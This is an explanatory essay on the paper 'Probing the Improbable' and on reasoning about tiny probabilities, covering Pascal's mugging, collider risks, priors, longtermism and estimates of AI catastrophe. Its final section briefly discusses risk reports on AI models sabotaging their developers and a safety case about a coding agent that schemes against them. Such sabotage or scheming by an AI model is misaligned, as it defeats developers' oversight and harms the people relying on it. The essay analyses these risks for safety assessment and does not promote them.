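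The mugger reminds Pascal that "we are all fallible, right?" while pressing him for a probability. Bostrom thanks Ord for comments but does not cite "Probing the Improbable", though its argument would help the mugger. Suppose Pascal answers that, given the laws of physics, the chance that the mugger will keep his promise is only one in 10³⁰. The offer of 10¹⁸ days is then worth a trillionth of a day, and he should refuse. But his figure holds only if his argument is sound. Suppose he gives the argument a one-in-a-million chance of being unsound, and the mugger a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping his promise in that case. The overall probability is then at least one in 10¹⁵, and the expected gain is at least 1,000 days. A second, independent argument, as reliable as the first, would lower the floor to one in 10²¹ and make the offer worthless again. But the mugger could offset this by adding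 six zeros to his promise, and he can do that more easily than Pascal can find a third argument.

The calculation depends on the one-in-a-billion chance staying the same while the promise grows. If the probability of payment given a failed argument falls at least as fast as the promise rises, a larger promise doesn't make the offer more attractive. Pascal reasons this way earlier in the dialogue, when the offer is still money. He gives the mugger a one-in-1,000 chance of returning ten times the wallet's contents but a much lower chance of returning 2,000 times, since he doubts the mugger has that much. He later gives a single probability to the mugger keeping *any* promise, however extravagant, which may be a mistake.

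"Probing the Improbable" does not oblige us to act on tiny probabilities. It shows that we must consider P(X|¬A), the risk if the argument behind an estimate fails, but it sets no minimum for that risk. Ord and colleagues also accept that very small probabilities can be correct. They credit Yudkowsky with observing that nobody could run a lottery otherwise.

### Dropping a pencil

Ord and colleagues denied that their argument would forbid dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous. Only the difference between the two risks matters to the choice, and if they are equal, the expected losses cancel.

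The cancellation has to be very exact. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, a difference of 1.5 in 10 billion between the two probabilities amounts to about one expected death. Nobody could measure a difference that small. The reply works because nobody has any reason to think that dropping the pencil is more or less dangerous than not dropping it.

A mugger's threat gives some reason to expect the harm he describes. Yudkowsky pointed out that if the vast payoffs do not cancel exactly, any tiny difference left over will dominate the decision. His readers argued about whether they do cancel. One compared paying the mugger to typing "QWERTYUIOP", which might conceivably cause vast suffering outside the simulation but is no more likely to cause it than to prevent it. Another answered that the mugger has said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third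 thought human honesty was a poor guide, because the mugger is either not an ordinary human or has opened with an outrageous lie. That weakens the evidence but does not restore the symmetry, because with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, the payoffs would cancel only if the threat were no evidence at all.

A physical mechanism can also break the symmetry. Physicists had described how a collider might make a black hole, but nobody had described how leaving it off might do so. However, anyone can invent a mechanism, as Adams did with the pencilet. It would be just as easy to invent a particle that destroys the world unless people keep dropping pencils. So a mechanism should count only to the extent that there is reason to believe in it.

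Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper, had suggested something similar in an October 2008 blog post, *It is hard not to write satire*. He discussed a physics paper rebutting the claim, which critics had made in court, that the LHC's liquid helium coolant might explode. Sandberg counted about seven independent arguments against an explosion. If each had a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all seven failing would be one in 10²¹. The method of "Probing the Improbable" can therefore also give reason to dismiss a suspected danger, although the result depends on the arguments being independent.

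Sandberg then asked when physicists may ignore a disaster scenario without writing a rebuttal. He proposed screening such scenarios by their prior plausibility. The idea that the LHC might create killer tomatoes gets an extremely low prior. The idea that it might create black holes gets a higher, though still very low, prior because it fits physical theories that nobody has ruled out.

He was not satisfied with this. He did not believe that God would punish humanity for running the collider, but he found it hard to say that vengeful gods were so much less likely than extra dimensions that only the extra dimensions deserved a safety review. Billions of people would consider the gods more likely. He also worried that people would study the risks that are easy to estimate and miss larger ones. For global catastrophes, he concluded, the set of barely possible dangers is so large and vague that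 there is no rational way to tell which ones are safe to ignore. Screening by plausibility rules out cases like the tomatoes, but in harder cases the result depends on which priors are chosen.

### When doubt lowers the estimate

In the collider case, doubt about the argument raises the estimated risk. In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained how doubt can instead lower an estimate. He was answering people who chose charities by multiplying rough guesses together. Some argued that preventing extinction must be the best cause, because "any imaginable probability of success" would give it the highest expected value.

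Karnofsky begins with the example of BeerAdvocate, a review site that scores each beer as if it already had ten average reviews of 3.66 stars out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore gets about 3.97, while one with a hundred gets about 4.88. The less evidence there is, the closer the score stays to the average.

He applies the same idea to the value of an action. Suppose experience suggests that the values of actions follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that a particular action is worth X, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is s. Combining the two gives an adjusted value of:

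X / (1 + s²)

If X is 10 and s is 1, the adjusted value is 5. The mugger's claim is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, so Karnofsky sets s equal to X, which makes the adjusted value X/(X² + 1). The table compares this with a cruder correction, which gives the claim a 99.99% chance of being worthless and a 0.01% chance of being exactly right.

| Claimed value (X) | Value after the 99.99% correction | Value after Karnofsky's adjustment |
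|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

The 99.99% correction sounds severe, but the mugger can always overcome it by promising more. With Karnofsky's adjustment, a bigger promise is worth less.

Like Alexander's return to the prior, Karnofsky's adjustment moves an estimate back towards its value before the doubtful argument. If a safety report lowered the estimate of a risk, doubting the report raises it again. A mugger's claim raises the estimated value of handing over five dollars far above what experience suggests, so doubting the claim lowers it.

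Ord replied in the comments that he agreed about using priors, and linked to "Probing the Improbable" as his own work on correcting naive estimates. Karnofsky objected that the paper used a method he rejected, and cited the passage in which Ord and colleagues allow for a 90% chance that they are mistaken. Ord answered that the paper was consistent with Bayesian probability, but that a normal or log-normal prior was wrong for both the paper's case and the mugger's. He did not explain why, because that would have been off-topic.

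Ord seems right about the paper, because a catastrophe either happens or does not, and averaging two probabilities for it is a different task from estimating the size of a benefit. The mugger's case is harder to settle because it depends on the prior. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a value above X falls much faster than X grows, so Karnofsky's prior practically rules out vast benefits before the mugger makes any claim. Under a distribution with a fatter tail, vast benefits can be rare and still dominate the average. Someone who is unsure which prior is right has to give the fatter-tailed one some weight, and this is the same kind of uncertainty about an argument that "Probing the Improbable" describes.

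Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, did use fat tails, but worked with medians because the means were unrealistically high. He thought his points applied to means as well. But expected value is a mean, so his analysis of medians does not fully answer Ord.

Karnofsky's other objection applies whatever the shape of the prior. Suppose a charity claims that a donation will save 10⁵⁰ lives. A donor who isn't confident enough to put the probability below one in a million concludes that the donation will save at least 10⁴⁴ lives in expectation. The donor has gone from confusion to near-certainty about a very surprising conclusion. Also, doubtful claims cannot all have a probability of at least one in a million, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims cannot add up to more than 1.

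Karnofsky did not think people should lower small probabilities whenever they feel uncertain. He wanted to be someone who would gladly pay a dollar for a *reliable* 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N was, but would not give a dollar to a stranger who promised the same thing.

### One in a million

The word "Pascalian" can also make people dismiss risks they should take seriously. Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, had heard people say they were falling for Pascal's wager because they put a risk at only one in 1,000. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, he argues that nobody should dismiss a risk as Pascalian if its probability is one in a million or higher.

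His main example is aviation. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and a failure leads to a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines still design aircraft to land on one engine, and pilots still rehearse engine failures that most of them will never experience. People admire this caution and don't see it as giving in to Pascal's mugger. Similarly, astronomers look for asteroids that could devastate the planet, though Lewis puts the chance of such an impact at about one in a million to one in 10 million per century.

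Lewis also shows that a strict cutoff is awkward, because whether a risk falls below it can depend on whether repeated exposures are counted separately or together. By his rough estimate, crossing a road without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million. Someone who ignored risks that small would never look, but crossing that way once a day for 70 years would lead to about 0.2 expected serious injuries.

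This helps Ord and colleagues by showing that a risk of just over one in a million, the result of their worked example, is not too small to act on. But airlines know their failure rates from millions of flights, while the figure in "Probing the Improbable" is the product of two illustrative guesses. By Karnofsky's standard, the two figures should not be given the same weight. Lewis also limits his claim, since he thinks that one in 10 billion is "reasonably pascalian" and that different rules might apply at one in 10⁶⁰.

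### A small chance of an enormous future

The philosopher Richard Chappell (2025) cites "Probing the Improbable" at the start of his post *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* and applies its reasoning to the value of the future. He uses it to defend longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. He argues that even if a model in which little is at stake deserves 99% credence, a 1% credence in a model with enormous stakes makes the expected stakes enormous, unless some opposite possibility cancels them.

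One of Chappell's targets was Thorstad, who had argued that preventing extinction is unlikely to have overwhelming value unless humanity is in a "time of perils", a period of high risk that will give way to lasting safety. Otherwise, a civilisation that survives one danger will soon succumb to another. Thorstad thought the time of perils hypothesis was probably false. Chappell answered that Thorstad's conclusion requires the hypothesis to have a vanishingly small probability, not just to be probably false.

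Thorstad calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit". Someone gives an implausible claim a modest probability without substantial new evidence, then argues from the size of the stakes. He also quotes the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who starts from Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain 10⁵² happy people. A 0.01% chance that this is right gives 10⁴⁸ expected people. Reducing existential risk by one part in 10²⁰ would then create 10²⁸ extra lives in expectation, far more than any charity could save today.

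Thorstad objects that anyone can name scenarios with huge stakes. His example is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give it a probability below one in 10¹⁰⁰. Most detailed claims about the far future must have tiny probabilities, because they exclude one another. The versions of the time of perils that produce the largest values are very detailed. In them, risk is perhaps 10 to 20% this century, falls by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stays low for a million or even a billion years. Thorstad does not think it obvious that this combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even one in 10¹⁵.

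He adds that the gambit weakens with repetition. If the case in Bentham's Bulldog's example also needed seven other independent claims to be true, each with a 0.01% chance, the expected number of lives would fall from 10²⁸ to one.

Chappell replied that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible, and that Thorstad could not treat his own priors as the default and demand extensive argument from everyone else. He thought Thorstad was the overconfident one, for apparently assuming that humanity could not colonise other star systems within 2,000 years. He also said that his post was about how to reason with a 1% credence, and did not try to persuade anyone who thought the credence should be negligible. That is a fair defence of the post, but it gives no argument for the 1% figure. Chappell agrees that some claims deserve less than 1%, since he dismisses Pascal's muggers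 by giving their claims vanishingly low credence.

A commenter on Chappell's post, tobycrisford, argued that believers in a long future are overconfident too, since they must think that extinction will be almost impossible in some distant century. He later withdrew the objection. If the risk in the Nth century is about one in N, no century looks implausibly safe, yet the expected length of the future is infinite. This pattern of risk makes a long future easier to believe in, but any credence in it, however small, would outweigh everything else, which is what made the mugging seem absurd.

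Thorstad's post does not mention "Probing the Improbable", and its criticism does not apply to the paper's first claim, because showing that a reported risk of one in a billion is too low does not require assuming an enormous future. The two are alike in that each puts the burden of proof on the other side. Ord and colleagues wanted an argument before anyone set P(X|¬A) very low for the LHC, while Thorstad would start from a trivial probability and ask for an argument to raise it.

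## What does the argument imply for estimates of AI catastrophe?

"Probing the Improbable" is about estimates close to zero, but many published estimates of AI catastrophe are much higher. Ord's own estimate in *The Precipice* was about one in 10 over the next century. If the argument behind such a high estimate is unsound, the risk may well be lower, so the paper's upward correction need not apply.

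The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude ceiling on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. With a ceiling that low, someone could block almost any project by claiming that it might end the world, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. Price thought this worry was reasonable in general but not relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny".

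*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports asking 241 language models from 33 developers the same survey question. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. AI researchers who answered the question disagreed far more. The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because they learned from much the same human writing. It does suggest what estimate is typical of that writing.

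### Which way doubt moves an estimate

Two invented examples show how the formula treats high and low estimates. Suppose an argument puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10%. A reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is. The total is:

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 1% = 7.3%

Doubt has lowered the estimate. Now suppose that a safety argument puts the risk at 0.01%, and that the reader gives it a 10% chance of being flawed and a 5% risk if it fails:

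0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 0.5%

This time the estimate has gone up by a factor of about 50.

The risk if the argument fails, P(X|¬A), is a guess in both cases, but the guess matters much more in the safety argument. Depending on the guess, the total ranges from 7% to 37% in the first example, and from 0.009% to about 10%, more than a thousandfold, in the safety argument. The first estimate could also go up if the reader thought the risk given a flawed argument was above 10%.

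In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal warns against picking a few percent for P(X|¬A) simply because nobody knows the value. Titotal gives the example of Ed, who knows nothing about supervolcanoes. Asked for the chance that Yellowstone will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, Ed says 5%, because 1% would feel overconfident. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000.

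The format of a question can affect people's probability estimates even more than its topic. In a survey that titotal describes, college graduates gave a median 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers mentioned some unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. At least one of those medians is badly wrong, and a reader who picks 5% for P(X|¬A) may be similarly misled by the format.

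### From single numbers to ranges

Sandberg and Ord, who co-wrote "Probing the Improbable", later worked on a different kind of uncertainty. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), they and Eric Drexler asked why humanity sees no sign of aliens when common estimates imply that there should be many civilisations. Those estimates multiply several factors together, using a single best guess for each. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord instead drew a value for each factor at random from the published estimates, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. This produces a distribution, which can have a high average and still give a large probability to there being no aliens. Scott Alexander explained this with a coin toss in which God creates 10 billion civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is 5 billion, but seeing none would not be surprising.

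Bates applied this method to AI in *Dissolving AI Risk*. The essay was an entry for a prize that the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, had offered for arguments that would change its views on AI. It used a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which AI causes a catastrophe only if six things all happen, including companies having strong incentives to build powerful AI and the AI gaining enough power to disempower humanity. Bates asked 42 people from online forums how likely each step was. Multiplying the pooled answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. A simulation then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times.

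In a chain like this, low estimates affect the result more than high ones. If one step has a probability of 10%, the product cannot exceed 10%, however high the other five are. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, while around 5% of them were 50% or higher. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the result back to a probability. The ordinary average was about 9.6%.

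Readers objected to the use of the geometric mean. The simulation gave a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35%, or about 2.7%, to the overall probability, so it cannot be 1.6%. The formula in "Probing the Improbable" also uses an ordinary weighted average. One reason to prefer the geometric mean was that it has done well in tests of how to combine different people's forecasts, but most of the 5,000 combinations were not forecasts anyone had made.

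Mixing different people's answers at each step can also distort the result. One reader imagined Aida, who gives each of the six steps a 10% chance, and Bjorn, who gives each 99%. Aida's overall estimate is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so the average of the two is 47%. If a simulation picks between them separately at each step, the average falls to about 2.6%, because this ignores that someone who gives one step a low chance is more likely to give the others a low chance too.

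Bates replied by redoing the calculation with each respondent's answers kept together. The ordinary average was then 17.3%, close to the original 18.7%, and the geometric mean was 2.3%. The fall to 1.6% therefore comes mostly from the choice of average and partly from mixing respondents' answers. Bates cared more about the claim that an average risk of 10% or so may reflect a good chance of very low risk and a smaller chance of very high risk, and that claim still holds. It could matter to a funder, because the two situations call for different plans.

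### When the model is wrong

All of this concerns parameter uncertainty within a fixed six-step structure, which assumes that many things must go wrong before a catastrophe happens. Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, had argued that humanity will avoid catastrophe only if many things go right. A reader pointed out that the same survey method would probably give a much higher risk if applied to a model like Soares's.

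In a 2023 follow-up, Bates changed the model's structure to a race between an AI catastrophe, an unrelated disaster, and a solution to alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Going by the survey's median dates, the catastrophe comes between 2054 and 2057, before the solution in 2060. But respondents' dates varied widely, so the solution came first in some simulations. The risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, although some of that drop was because other disasters came first, not because alignment was solved. One change of structure lowered the estimate by about a third, which is a good reason to test more structures, but it doesn't show how likely it is that all of them are wrong, or how high the risk would be in that case.

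Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticised a similar model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. Their model treats the ways humanity might survive AI as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese, so disaster happens only if every layer fails. Grossi argued that someone with no information about the layers should put the probability of doom higher than it first appears, because of how the layers are related.

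Grossi also thought that option uncertainty and state-space uncertainty affect any such estimate. In decision theory, option uncertainty is about what an action would lead to, and state-space uncertainty is about whether the list of possible situations is complete. State-space uncertainty overlaps with argument-level uncertainty, since leaving out a possibility can make a whole argument unsound. It is also hard to quantify. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), researchers dispute both the structure and the parameters of AI risk scenarios, and they usually handle this by discussing several scenarios instead of assigning explicit probabilities.

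### Can governments use the numbers?

Perhaps governments should ignore these estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that a forecaster has only a few ways to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction from AI. Insurers can use data on similar drivers, but nothing similar to AI extinction has happened. Astronomers have a theory that lets them estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but there is no comparable theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%.

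A forecaster's good track record doesn't do much to show that their estimates of rare disasters are accurate, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives an estimate below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure which was better. Someone could therefore overestimate the probability of rare disasters by orders of magnitude without anyone being able to tell from their scores.

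They also quote Bostrom's restatement of "Probing the Improbable" and accept that forecasters should allow for mistakes in their models. But no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is, so forecasters who follow this advice have to guess. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the resulting estimate as a measurement.

But a government that does nothing about AI because the estimates are guesses is also guessing that the risk is low enough to ignore. Price had already asked those who dismissed the risk whether they had allowed for the possibility that they were wrong. He also thought rough numbers were unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. His example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers had aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman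 surveyed estimated it at about one in 100.

The disagreement is mostly about who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on a government that wants to limit people's freedom, such as by restricting the open release of AI models. Price put it on anyone who wants to dismiss the danger, because wrongly ignoring it could do so much harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against heavy restrictions supported only by a risk estimate, and weaker against precautions that are easy to take, which may be worthwhile even if the risk is well below 1%.

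### The top of the list

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspected that the estimates were too high, partly because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to go into the field. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026), titotal gave a statistical reason for the same suspicion, the optimizer's curse. When error-prone estimates are ranked, the highest one tends to be too high. A threat can rank first because it is dangerous or because someone overestimated it, and when the errors are large, overestimation is the more likely explanation.

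To see how large the effect might be, titotal simulated a researcher who ranks 100 threats. The true risks follow a power law, a pattern found in earthquakes and wars. The minimum risk is one in 10 million, and a risk ten times as high is about ten times as rare. The researcher's errors have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about two-thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. In one run, the researcher gave the top-ranked threat a 6.64% chance of ending humanity, but its true risk was 0.00002%. Over thousands of runs, the median overestimate for the top-ranked threat was a factor of about 60,000.

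The size of the effect depends heavily on the settings:

| Change to the model | Typical overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| 10 threats | About 1,000 times |
| 1,000 threats | About 1 million times |
| Standard deviation of errors one order of magnitude smaller | About 100 times less than before |
| Every threat underestimated by a factor of 1,000 on average | Still about 10 times |

The overestimate can disappear if all the settings are favourable at once, and it reaches a factor of a trillion if they are all unfavourable. titotal also left out correlated errors, which would probably weaken the curse.

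The commenter dan.pandori objected that the settings fully explain the result, since the true risks span only about two orders of magnitude while the errors span eight. In reply, titotal tried a run with smaller errors and more variation in the true risks. The top threat was still typically overestimated by a factor of more than 100.

Another commenter, Jack_S, objected that the model practically excludes high risks from the start. With the original settings, the chance that any one threat has a true risk above 1% is one in 100,000, so the chance that at least one of the 100 does is about one in 1,000. If an estimate of 10% is 60,000 times too high, the true risk is under two in a million. Someone who already believes that serious threats are this rare should distrust a high estimate, as with Karnofsky's adjustment. But the model provides no evidence that they are this rare, and titotal names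 the power law as the assumption most likely to be wrong.

They also disagreed about how concern about AI arose. In the past, titotal suggested, a few early thinkers may have overestimated the risk and passed the error on through closely connected communities. Jack_S answered that many people had identified the danger independently, often before anyone ranked it against other threats, and that evidence from recent AI systems had since strengthened the case. The curse is stronger the more people adopted each other's numbers instead of judging the arguments for themselves. Both have probably happened, and we can't tell from the simulation in what proportion.

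As a commenter called MaxReith pointed out, if all the estimates are equally uncertain, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best one to work on, even if that estimate is much too high. This changes when some estimates are more uncertain than others. titotal simulated this case with 50 "grounded" threats and 50 "speculative" ones, whose errors had twice the standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. The top speculative threat was typically estimated to be 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one was actually about four times as dangerous as the speculative one. Ord's table lists the risk from AI as 100 times the risk from nuclear war, but he could consistently think nuclear war is the greater danger if he considered the AI figure much less certain.

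"Probing the Improbable" and titotal's model both deal with estimates that stand out because they are extreme. Ord and colleagues consider reports that claim a tiny risk, where an error has probably made the figure too low, while titotal considers the threats that rank highest, where an error has probably made it too high. Someone could accept both arguments, raising the estimate for exploding stars and lowering the one for AI.

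### Developers' safety arguments

AI companies also publish arguments that the risk from their own models is low, and the upward correction does apply to these arguments. For example, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

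METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its February 2026 claim that the risk from models automating research was very low.

A high probability that a safety argument is flawed, P(¬A), does not show that the risk of catastrophe is high. The probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, P(X|¬A), is low as long as the model lacks the ability to do catastrophic harm. This reassurance will weaken as models become more capable, even if the safety argument gets no worse.

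It is also hard to make P(¬A) small. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied a fragment of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. Its main claim was that an AI system posed no unacceptable risk of helping with cyberattacks. All seven parts of the fragment had to be right. If the parts are independent and equally reliable, 95% confidence in the whole requires 99.3% confidence in each, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95, and 99.9% confidence in the whole requires about 99.986% in each. Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify such high confidence about a new technology, and thought that confidence in a complete safety case could easily fall very low, even to zero.

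Zero confidence in a safety case means only that the argument gives no assurance, not that harm is certain. Barrett and colleagues sketch a relationship in which belief in a system's safety depends on the strength of the claim and the confidence in the argument, with no separate term for the risk if the argument fails. Without that term, a decision-maker cannot tell whether a weak safety case for a harmless system is more or less worrying than a strong one for a dangerous system.

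Their suggestions resemble those in "Probing the Improbable". They want outsiders to look for flaws in a developer's safety case, and they think several different arguments for the same claim might give more confidence than one long chain of reasoning. They also tried having language models play the experts who assign probabilities, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate.

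*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies the same safety-case method to an AI coding agent that schemes against its developers and to a future superintelligence. The ways the coding agent could cause harm are easier to list and guard against. It is much harder to know whether such a list is complete for a superintelligence that does not exist yet.
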